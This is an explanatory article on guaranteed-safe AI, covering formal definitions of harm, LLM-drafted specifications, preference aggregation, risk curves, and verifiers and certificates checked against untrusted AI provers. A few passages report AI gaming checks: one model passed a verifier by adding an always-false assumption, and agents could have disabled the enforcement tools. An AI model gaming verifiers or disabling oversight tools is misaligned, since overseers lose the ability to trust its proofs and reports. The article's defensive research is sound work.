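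Comparing totals can also hide harm to individuals. Suppose that out of 100 patients, a drug saves 30 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. Deaths fall by 20, so the drug passes a specification that only compares total deaths. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures the harm rate, the share of people who end up worse off under one action than they would have under another. The drug's harm rate is 10%.

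No experiment can show what happens to the same patient both with and without the drug. If 40% of untreated patients and 20% of treated patients die in a trial, the share of patients who die because of the drug could be anything from 0 to 20%. A verifier would have to use the upper figure or make an assumption that no trial can test.

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that the harm rate can also rank treatments in a circle. Its example uses three hypothetical options for tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

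| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 of patients die (rank 1); 5/6 keep a latent infection (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop an extensively drug-resistant infection (rank 2); 1/2 recover, with some side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant infection (rank 3); 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

At least half of the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that always switched to a treatment at least as likely to help as to harm would end up giving weak antibiotics, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

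Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility, which can't produce a circle but again allows some patients to die so that others live. Operators who prefer to limit the harm rate can avoid the circle by keeping the same baseline whenever they renew a policy's approval.

### A causal definition of harm

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general definition of harm as a starting point. It simplifies the definition in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) and uses a causal model, in which equations determine each variable from its causes. To find out what would have happened under a different action, we change the action in the model and recalculate everything that depends on it.

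The definition adds two things to the causal model. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned, and there is a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
2. Some alternative action would have led to an outcome with a higher utility.

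Suppose an AI system chooses treatment A for a patient, who ends up with a utility of 0.4. Treatment B would have led to 0.7, and the default is 0.6. Choosing A harmed the patient because 0.4 is below both 0.6 and 0.7. If the default were 0.3, choosing A would not count as harm, because 0.4 is above the default.

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), also measures the amount of harm. It subtracts the actual utility from either the default utility or the alternative's utility, whichever is lower. If the result is negative, the harm is zero.

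| Actual utility | Default | Utility under B | Harm | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | No | 0 |

The first and last rows describe the same events, so whether the AI system harmed the patient depends only on the default. A default of 0.6 might be the usual result at a good hospital, and 0.3 the usual result without any treatment. Choosing between them means deciding what the patient was entitled to expect. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues argue that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are the norm, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They consider this flexibility in the default an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree.

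The simplified definition gives the wrong result when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone there. Without the bomb the refugees would still have died, so the second condition fails and, under this definition, the drone did no harm. The full definition fixes this by letting us hold some facts at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees and remove the bomb, the refugees survive, so the drone harmed them.

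Another of their examples shows a drawback of this correction. A self-driving car can either steer into a fence, which injures the driver (utility 0.5), or hit a stationary car, which injures him more severely (utility 0). The default is 1, for no injury. Under the full definition, both options harm the driver, because he would be uninjured if we removed one collision and held fixed that the other did not happen. The car therefore could not satisfy a specification that forbade all harm. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not really have been worse. Only hitting the stationary car is strict harm, so a ban on strict harm would allow the car to steer into the fence. But the driver might argue that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. Adding this option to the model makes hitting the fence strict harm too,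 so the verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that under this definition an action can never count as harmful if the victim's utility stays at or above the default. If the default is 0.6 and Alice robs Bob, lowering his utility from 0.9 to 0.7, the robbery does not count as harmful. Defenders of the definition can raise Bob's default to 0.9, since defaults may depend on context, but they must then know that robbery is harmful before they can choose the default.

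Richens and his co-authors compare each action with a default action instead. Beckers and colleagues reply that if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them can never harm anyone, even a patient who has a severe allergic reaction to the drug.

Deciding whether an action caused harm is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because models for judging harm will have few variables. That is plausible for a court case about one accident, but a verifier would have to apply the definition of harm to every possible future in a large world model.

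### Conditions that avoid defining harm

Some researchers look for conditions that are meant to be sufficient for safety, even though many safe systems violate them. One proposed condition is that an AI system should have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. In a causal diagram, the system has such an incentive if a path leads from its action to its reward through a variable outside the task.

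Suppose a system forecasts electricity demand and earns a reward for accuracy. If customers see and react to the forecasts, the system can increase its reward by making forecasts that push demand towards the predicted value. Its developers can remove this incentive by rewarding it only for forecasts that nobody sees before the day is over. But a forecast that customers do see could cause panic as a side effect, so this condition is not quite enough to ensure safety. The condition also excludes any system whose job is to change the world, such as a grid controller.

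Davidad hoped to find Q in the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, which Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant were trying to formalise. In a simple version, we divide the world into a person's inside I, a boundary B that includes the skin and senses, and the environment E. The boundary is intact if

P(Iₜ₊₁ | Iₜ, Bₜ, Eₜ) = P(Iₜ₊₁ | Iₜ, Bₜ).

Once we know the present state of the person and the boundary, the environment gives no further information about the person's next state. A bullet that is in the air at one moment and in the body at the next violates this condition. The condition is appealing because it does not depend on what people want, so it could protect people with very different values.

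Whether the simple version rules out a bullet depends on the length of a time step. If the steps are very short, the bullet spends a moment in the skin, so it enters through the boundary like everything else. A workable definition has to say which changes to the boundary are acceptable. It also has to allow surgery that the patient has agreed to, and perhaps forbid manipulation, which enters through the eyes and ears just as honest advice does. Starving someone does not cross the boundary at all. Davidad also wanted the specification to guarantee some minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living.

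### Learning specifications from people

AI systems could instead learn a specification from what people do or say. In reward learning, the most common approach, a system looks for a reward function that explains a person's choices. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, do not determine a unique reward function.

Russell's paperclip game illustrates this. Suppose a paperclip and a staple are together worth $1 to Harriet. Given how the robot responds, she does best to make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 45 and 55 cents. However many times the robot watches her do this, it cannot narrow that range. If it later had to choose between making 100 paperclips and 100 staples, a wrong guess could cost her almost $11.

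The inferred reward also depends on what the system assumes about people. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well, and the moves alone are consistent with both. A specification can allow for this ambiguity by including every reward function that fits the data and requiring acceptable results under all of them. As with a credal set, if the set of reward functions is wide, this requirement would rule out many useful policies. Learned reward functions are also usually neural networks, which auditors can't read.

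### Specifications drafted by language models

Language models can draft formal specifications for people to check. A draft that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because a policy can satisfy the weak draft and still cause harm. An overly strict draft rejects acceptable behaviour, which mainly reduces performance.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a weak specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

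A verifier cannot detect omissions from a specification. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues tested a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those included no requirements for their results. The method's example prompt included none either, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality, not the method. Their own system required every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests.

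It is hard to measure how often the specifications themselves are wrong. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models from late 2025 write specifications for 164 programming tasks. A specification passed if there was proof that it accepted every correct example and no proof that it accepted a wrong one. The best model scored 28%. But even when experts had written the specifications, the best model could prove that only 30% of them accepted the correct examples. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

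In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by checking meaning directly. They had AI systems translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 198 of them (87%), but human reviewers found that at least 54 of those translations (27%) did not match the original statement.

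One faulty translation into Lean concerned a set of matrices closed under products and inverses. The translation looked literal, and one of three reviewers gave it full marks. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, which made the translated statement false.

Newer models do much better. An automatic judge rejected some translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review of those rejections found only one real error by GPT-6 Astra and three by Opus 5.5, or 0.5% and 1.4% of their valid translations. These are minimum rates, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted.

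People also make mistakes when writing specifications. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) combined a language model with automatic tests that slightly alter a correct output and check whether the specification rejects the result. Only five of 188 specifications didn't match the intent, because they were too strict or wrong in some details. The same tests found flaws in 11.2% of the human-written specifications in one benchmark and, with help from an AI prover, in 8.5% of those in another.

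Small error rates add up in a long specification. If each of 200 clauses has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the specification has only a 13% chance of being free of errors. The benchmarks also consist of short, self-contained tasks with clear answers, whereas a specification for a power grid has to settle questions that its writers may never have considered.

Reviewers can use several methods to find the errors. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), ordinary test cases exposed weak specifications that Claude Opus 4.5 had written and the verifier had accepted. Adding tests that should fail helped in a few more cases. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a formal rule into ordinary language and then back into formal language. If the two formal versions are not equivalent, some of the meaning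 has probably changed in translation. A misreading that stays the same throughout would pass this check.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. A tool called TiCoder does something similar for programs. It shows the user examples where different interpretations of a request give different results. Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly evaluated from 40% to 84%.

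For a power grid, one draft might define a blackout as a loss of power to at least 1,000 homes, and another as one that lasts more than an hour. A search for plans that only one draft allows could then produce a plan that cuts off 900 homes for a week, which the first allows, and a plan that cuts off 5,000 homes for fifty minutes every evening, which the second allows. Operators who reject both plans learn that they need both rules. But if neither draft mentions hospitals, comparing the drafts will not reveal the omission.

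## Combining the preferences of many people in one specification

Someone who depends on a ventilator at home would notice that a power grid specification leaves out hospitals and home patients. A factory owner might notice that it allows brief dips in voltage, which can ruin a production run. Consulting more people helps find omissions, but it also reveals disagreements that better drafting can't remove.

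A law can leave some of these disagreements open. For example, Parliament can require a grid company to take "reasonable" care and let the courts decide later what that means. But a verifier needs exact limits before it can start, so someone must decide in advance which harms count, how probable each is allowed to be, and who bears the remaining risk. If a shortage forces the controller to cut off one district, the specification either protects particular districts or leaves the choice to the controller.

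### Societal risk curves

One way to state such limits is a societal risk curve, which gives the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. The curve usually plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N. In an October 2024 call for research on the social side of the Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple proposed adapting these curves from industries such as nuclear energy and aviation.

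Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in guidance from 2001, set one point on such a curve. It considers an industrial site's risk intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people have a more than one in 5,000 chance of happening each year. Analysts often extend this point to accidents of other sizes by making F inversely proportional to N, which gives F = 0.01/N. The Netherlands long used a steeper curve, F = 0.001/N², as a guide value for hazardous sites.

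| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended (per year) | Dutch guide value (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The columns are not fully comparable, because the British figure is an outer limit and Dutch authorities could exceed theirs if they gave reasons. The slopes still reflect different attitudes to disaster, since an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer on the British line and a hundred times rarer on the Dutch line. A specification for an AI system that runs a chemical plant could include each row as a separate clause.

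Such a curve counts deaths regardless of who dies, so a plant could satisfy it while the same few neighbours bore all the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Chauncey Starr's distinction between societal and individual risk, which often conflict. A specification may therefore need a separate limit on the risk to each person.

The limit for one site also doesn't cap the total risk across sites. If 100 AI systems each used the full British allowance, we would expect an accident with at least 50 deaths about once every 50 years. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra safeguards, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that their safety frameworks often have no explicit criteria for the total risk from a system. The companies also have no socially accepted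 risk tolerance for AI to adopt.

### Three ways to choose a policy

Dalrymple's call also asked for bargaining rules to settle differences that discussion can't resolve. Suppose a city, a factory and a village share a grid that will be short of power this winter. Forecasters use the world model to predict the results of three possible policies, and each party scores those results. A score of 0 means the result is no better than the fallback, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree, and 100 means it is the best result the party can imagine.

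| Policy | City | Factory | Village | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cut off the village first | 90 | 80 | 10 | 180 | 72,000 | 10 |
| B: move some factory work to the night, with short cuts in the village | 70 | 60 | 30 | 160 | 126,000 | 30 |
| C: equal cuts for everyone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 64,000 | 40 |

A has the highest sum, although the village gets almost nothing. B has the highest product of gains over the fallback, the criterion John Nash proposed in 1950. The product falls sharply as any party's gain approaches zero, but it still increases with large gains for the others. C gives every party the highest guaranteed minimum. Under C, the village gets 10 points more than under B, while the city gets 30 fewer and the factory 20 fewer.

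The parties could also fix a minimum in advance and maximise the sum among the policies that meet it. A minimum of 25 excludes A and leads to B, while a minimum of 45 excludes all three policies.

Adding scores only makes sense if a point means the same to everyone. If the village had used a scale from 0 to 1,000, its scores would have been 100, 300 and 400. C would then have had the highest sum and A the highest minimum, although nobody's preferences had changed. B would still have had the highest product, because all three products would have been ten times as large. This insensitivity to scale is the main technical attraction of Nash's rule, but it also means that the rule ignores real differences in intensity, such as the difference between an inconvenience and a danger to life.

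In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use another method to avoid comparing people's scores. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the set of all policies forms a geometric shape. For each person, they rank a policy by the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less. This lets them apply voting rules to an infinite number of policies.

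### The fallback and partly known preferences

Suppose emergency rules already favour the city and the factory, so that without an agreement they would get 50 and 40 points on the original scale. The city would refuse C, and A would beat B because its product of gains would be 40 × 40 × 10 = 16,000, compared with 20 × 20 × 30 = 12,000 for B. Suppose instead that the village owned generators worth 25 points to it, and the others again had nothing to fall back on. The village would then refuse A, and C would beat B by 24,000 to 21,000.

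Whoever decides what happens if people can't agree on a specification can decide the outcome. If an AI controller stays off until everyone agrees, anyone who benefits from the present system can hold out for better terms. If the developer may switch it on without an agreement, the people at risk have reason to accept almost any limit on it.

Policies between the original three may also do better. For the village's generators, alternating weekly between B and C would give a product of 27,500, if each party values the mixture at the average of its scores for B and C. Dalrymple's call asked for algorithms that search for such policies without too many rounds.

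In practice, planners will know people's preferences only partly, a problem that Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis lists as open. If the fallback is the original one and the planners know only that B is worth between 15 and 35 points to the village, B's product is between 63,000 and 147,000. A cautious planner who assumes the lowest value would choose A, whose product is 72,000, and so harm the village by giving it the policy it likes least.

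Another approach is to minimise regret, the largest amount by which a choice could fall short of the best one. Choosing A could fall short by 75,000 and choosing B by only 9,000, so this approach selects B. Asking the village would be better still. B has the highest product whenever the village values it at more than about 17 points, so one question could be enough.

### Limits from social choice theory

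Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, about rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. With three or more options, no such rule can handle every combination of rankings and also satisfy these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
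- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The theorem doesn't apply to bargaining rules because they use more information than rankings. Summing scores compares them between people, and Nash's product uses each person's gain from a fallback. People can dispute both kinds of information, as the grid example showed.

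*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) warns that simple aggregation methods can also produce logically inconsistent conclusions. This is a particular danger when people vote on a specification clause by clause. Suppose the grid can meet any two of three requirements: keep the factory running, keep the village supplied, and never overload the main line. The city votes for the factory and the line, the factory votes for itself and the village, and the village votes for itself and the line. Each clause passes by two votes to one, but no policy can satisfy all three.

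People may also misreport their preferences. If the village reports scores of 5 and 10 for A and B instead of 10 and 30, C has the highest product, and the village gets 40 points instead of 30. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people may have any preferences, every non-random procedure with at least three possible outcomes will sometimes reward a false report, unless it gives one person complete control.

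A majority vote would also have chosen A, since both the city and the factory prefer it. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules that protect minorities from such results. Each voter scores the options and marks the acceptable ones, and the rule produces a set of permitted options from which someone chooses later. Such a set resembles a safety specification more than a single election winner does. One of their examples is deciding which actions an autonomous grid may take without human approval.

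Their starting point is a result by Hervé Moulin. If at least one option must always remain, a group can have the power to veto at most the same share of the options as its share of the voters. Dong and colleagues recommend a somewhat stronger veto. A group can block an option that all its members find unacceptable if

(members of the group) ÷ (voters who accept the option) > share of options that the group does not unanimously prefer to it.

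Suppose everyone accepts B, only the village rejects A, and the city and factory both reject C. For A, the left side is 1/2, since one voter rejects it and two accept it. The village prefers both other policies to A, so the right side is 1/3, and the village can block A. Moulin's proportional veto would divide by all three voters, giving 1/3, which isn't enough because it only equals the right side. The city and factory can block C, so only B remains. Because this veto exceeds Moulin's limit, it sometimes blocks every policy, and the fallback then applies.

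Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets, one of which contained 319 votes on AI-generated answers to ethical questions. In 50 of those votes, a simple majority permitted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. In 52, the proportional veto permitted an answer that fewer than half the voters accepted. The recommended rule made neither mistake in any dataset. However, the analysis assumes that voters are truthful, and the data came from surveys and simulations, not from people setting risk limits for a real system.

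### Deliberation about AI rules

Dong and colleagues are part of a team led by Markus Brill that works on combining safety preferences. Brill's project also contributed to *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which treats two methods of training language models on human preferences as voting rules. The programme Dalrymple founded chose this team and five others for its sociotechnical work, with £3.4 million available for up to 18 months. One of the others, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, is designing ways for groups to deliberate over formal specifications. The remaining four study law-following AI, formal models of society, the governance of organisations that develop AI, and verification that protects private information.

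Deliberation may change what people want before anyone combines their preferences. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a trial from October 2025 in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. The organisers compared the participants with control groups, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion. Even with random samples, a 50% result would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for the national group and 14 for the Colorado group.

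*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI promising first steps. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic then combined and reworded the most popular principles and trained a model on the result.

Both this experiment and the Stanford trial dealt with rules in ordinary language. If a group agrees only that a controller should "rarely" cause a blackout, whoever translates its wishes into numbers must choose between a daily risk of 0.5% and one of 0.003%. AI could help larger groups deliberate, but Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern such a process well.

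### Public specifications and the people who can't read them

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI makes democratic oversight easier. Outsiders cannot meaningfully debate a system whose developers specify, train and evaluate it by opaque or secret methods. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state every assumption behind the claim that their system meets society's risk limits, and regulators and the public can challenge them. A published specification and world model would allow the same for AI, so the villagers could point to the clause that lets the controller cut them off first.

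But most villagers can't read temporal logic, and even experts overlook mistakes in short formal statements. A formal text may therefore move power from the developer to a small group of specialists. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone affected by an AI system as a stakeholder and accept that few will be experts. They suggest that people either deliberate with support or rely on intermediaries with technical knowledge, such as advocacy groups and regulators. They also want a democratic process to decide how much weight each group's preferences receive, since technical arguments could otherwise override public input.

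People can also judge a specification by its consequences. If someone shows the villagers that the specification allows a plan that cuts off 900 homes for a week, they can object without reading a formula. Their protection depends on who searches for such examples, and on whether the village can hire someone to search on its behalf. They also need the power to have the clause changed, which publication alone does not give them.

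## Checking that the specification holds

Once people settle on a specification, the remaining component is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from V0 to V10, again by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

Suppose a grid controller receives a forecast of high or low demand for each of 20 districts. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the controller mishandles exactly one.

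| Level | What the verifier does | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| V1 | Tries whatever forecasts the engineers think of | Those forecasts are safe |
| V2 | Tries a standard list of forecasts | The same, and controllers can be compared |
| V3 | Fills in a template at random | The sampled forecasts are safe |
| V4 | Chooses each forecast in response to the controller's earlier outputs | The same, after a more hostile search |
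| V5 | Also looks inside the controller and tries to flip its internal states | The same, after a better-informed search |
| V6 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every combination | The same, but an endless search would find the fault |
| V7 | Also starts where faults seem most likely | The same, and it will probably find the fault sooner |
| V8 | Also calculates how much it has covered so far | At most a known share remains unchecked |
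| V9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure | The true probability in the model is no higher |
| V10 | Proves such a bound briefly enough for people to follow | The same, and people can check the proof themselves |

V1 to V5 are kinds of testing, so they can easily miss the fault. An endless search at V6 or V7 would find it, but the engineers cannot tell whether they have searched long enough. A V8 verifier might report that it has checked 900,000 combinations and that 14% remain. A V9 proof covers every combination at once, so it would fail here and the engineers would learn that something is wrong.

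Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need V8 or above. V8 is the first level where a search that stops after a finite time shows how much it may have missed. But their Definition 3.1 also accepts estimates that converge only in the long run.

The Safeguarded AI programme accepted V7 to V9. The first version of its thesis asked for sound bounds, but later in 2024 Dalrymple widened the requirement to include AI systems that estimate probabilities from a world model. Nobody knew whether AI could find proofs for systems as complicated as a power grid. Estimates with only a long-run guarantee qualified if the method also searched for the worst case among the possibilities the model leaves open.

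The full record of a random search can serve as a kind of certificate for such an estimate. A checker confirms that the random numbers came from a public source and that every step followed the algorithm. This stops an AI system from trying many sets of random numbers and submitting the luckiest, but it does not show that the search was long enough.

### The grid's table as a certificate

Model checking is a family of methods that examine every state of a model. The backward calculation of the grid controller's worst-case blackout risk (0.455%) is one of these methods, and the table it produced is also a certificate.

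To check the table, we confirm that no entry is too low, given the entries for one hour less. With three hours left, the entries are 0.040% from Normal and 2.020% from Strained. The entry for four hours from Normal must therefore be at least 0.01 × 2.020% + 0.99 × 0.040% = 0.0598%. It is 0.060%, so it passes. If every entry passes, the last one is a sound bound, no matter who produced the table or how. Entries that are too high loosen the bound but don't invalidate it.

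For a fixed controller, finding the table takes about as much arithmetic as checking it. Finding it takes more when a planner also has to choose the controller. If the operators have 200 possible settings in each state, the planner has to calculate the worst case for all 200 at every step to find the safest one, while the checker only has to check the setting the planner chose.

The number of states limits this method. The 20 water pumps with one technician had 11.5 million states, so one column of a table would take about 92 megabytes. With 40 pumps, there would be 23 trillion states and a column would take 185 terabytes. Model checkers can sometimes avoid listing the states by describing large sets of them with a formula. In 1990, computer scientists used this technique on circuits with more than 10²⁰ states, although they were answering yes-or-no questions rather than bounding probabilities.

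### Turning an average into a bound

A much shorter certificate for the grid consists of three scores: 0 for Normal, 0.02 for Strained and 1 for Blackout.

From Normal, the average score an hour later is at most 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. From Strained, it is at most 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02, which is no higher than before. The average score therefore rises by at most 0.0002 an hour, and after 24 hours it is at most 0.0048. A blackout adds 1 to the score and no state has a negative score, so the probability of a blackout cannot exceed the average score. The risk is therefore at most 0.48%. This bound is slightly above the exact figure but within the operators' limit of 0.5%.

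A function that works in this way is a barrier certificate. In general, we need a function B of the state x that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) is never negative.
2. B(x) is at least 1 in every bad state.
3. From any state that is not bad, the average of B one step later is at most B(x) + c, whatever the model leaves open.

Now follow the system from its starting state x₀ and stop the clock if it reaches a bad state. After T steps, the average of B is at most B(x₀) + cT. It is also at least the probability that the system has reached a bad state, because of the first two conditions. Therefore

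P(bad state within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

If c is zero, B never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. The bound is then B(x₀) for any length of time.

Checking the three numbers for the grid took two short calculations, but someone had to find the numbers first. With 0.01 instead of 0.02 for Strained, the bound would have been 24%, and with 0.05 it would have been 1.2%. Both bounds are sound, but the operators could not have used the controller with either one.

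Barrier certificates also work when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a boiler room is x degrees from its target temperature. Each hour the heating halves x, and the weather then adds a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The room starts at x = 0 and must stay within 10 degrees of the target for 24 hours.

One candidate is B(x) = x²/100, which reaches 1 when the error is 10 degrees. Its average an hour later is (x²/4 + 1)/100, so it rises by at most 0.01 an hour on average, which gives a bound of 24%. Another candidate is B(x) = x⁴/10,000. If the weather follows a normal distribution, this function rises by at most 0.00036 an hour on average and gives a bound of 0.86%, while the true risk is less than one in a trillion.

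The first candidate is weaker, but it holds for any distribution with the stated average and standard deviation. The second assumes a normal distribution, which people would have to check against the world.

### Neural certificates

For a system with dozens of variables, nobody may be able to guess a suitable function. A neural certificate is a function of this kind that a neural network learns:

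1. The developers choose some states at random and train the network to meet the conditions there.
2. A verifier divides the whole range of states into small cells. For each cell, it calculates bounds on what the network can output and tests whether the conditions hold throughout.
3. If they fail somewhere, the developers add states from that cell to the training data and try again.
4. If they hold in every cell, the network is a valid certificate.

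The second step is essential because a network that meets the conditions at a million sampled states may break them between the samples. This step can fail even when the controller is safe, because the network may have learned a poor function or the cells may be too large for a precise calculation.

The check can still take a lot of computation. With 100 cells along each variable, two variables need 10,000 cells, four need 100 million and ten need 10²⁰. Verifiers can use larger cells where the function changes slowly, but in general this method handles far fewer variables than a national power grid has.

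In the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann describes neural certificates as a promising option for systems where an explicit proof may be infeasible, such as a power grid under a neural controller. Ammann wants the programme's software to store certificates with the world models they refer to, and to return a counterexample whenever a certificate fails. In the original thesis, Dalrymple also suggested using the verifier while a controller is still learning, so that the controller never tries actions the verifier would reject.

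### Letting an untrusted AI do the search

With all of these methods, as with ordinary proofs, an untrusted AI system can search for the certificate because a trusted checker accepts or rejects it.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies this principle to software verification. Most program verifiers translate the question of whether a program is correct into logical formulas, then use another program, called a solver, to check whether any values satisfy them. If none do, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no input breaks the specification. Anyone can check a satisfying set of values by substituting it into the formulas, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to inspect.

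A certificate gives the checker something to inspect. Take these four requirements on two true-or-false variables:

1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

The certificate has two steps. The first step uses requirements 1 and 2 to show that x must be true. If x were false, requirement 1 would make y true and requirement 2 would make y false. The second step uses requirements 3 and 4, which contradict each other in the same way when x is true. Because the certificate lists the requirements to use at each step, the checker never has to search, so it can be small enough for people to verify.

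AI agents wrote all the code and proofs in Philipp's system, including the checkers. A human only stated what the software should do and reviewed the specifications. For most types of certificate, separate agents built two checkers and proved them sound with different tools. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 Rust packages. For another kind of solver, both checkers accepted its 15,662 proofs.

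Philipp found flaws in five solvers. Four of them, including z3, which many program verifiers rely on, had declared satisfiable problems unsatisfiable. Three existing proof checkers also had flaws that could make them accept a false claim. Philipp cites an earlier system in which a language model learned to pass a verifier by adding an assumption that is always false, which makes any claim provable.

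Philipp also planted defects to test the system. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the surrounding process had six gaps, which Philipp then fixed. Those tools ran under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still have disabled them.

### What people still have to trust

As with the water tank, a certificate is only as good as the world model behind it. People have to trust three other things.

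Dalrymple and colleagues' figure of a few hundred lines covers only the core of a proof checker. Philipp's list of trusted components also includes compilers, input-file parsers, and part of the program verifier. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) also says that any safety proof requires a sound verifier.

Philipp's system prevents the agents from weakening a specification after review, but it cannot check whether the reviewed specification was right. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

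The verified system may not match the one in use. One solver in Philipp's study produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. In another test, swapping two commands in a checker made it print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate, and the altered checker still passed its own verification. Philipp then extended the verification to cover the printed verdict.

Neural controllers have a similar problem, because a proof may treat the network as an exact mathematical function while the computer that runs it rounds every number. A stretch goal in Dalrymple's thesis was to turn a verified network into a program that reliably computes the same function. A company that buys a verified controller also needs evidence that the proof applies to the controller it received.

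### Are proofs still too expensive?

The traditional objection to formal verification is the effort it requires. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that researchers have verified an operating system kernel and a compiler, but that engineers rarely use these methods, even for medical devices and aircraft, because of the work involved in writing proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) adds that when requirements change, people have to redo much of the verification.

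Verification could give excellent results when someone made the effort. Ammann's thesis cites an American military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. But the effort required grew steeply with the system's size.

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI could take over the work without being dangerous itself. They suggested an agent that would see only mathematics and computer science and act only by adding facts to a formal library. It would know little about the outside world, which would limit its ability to seek power.

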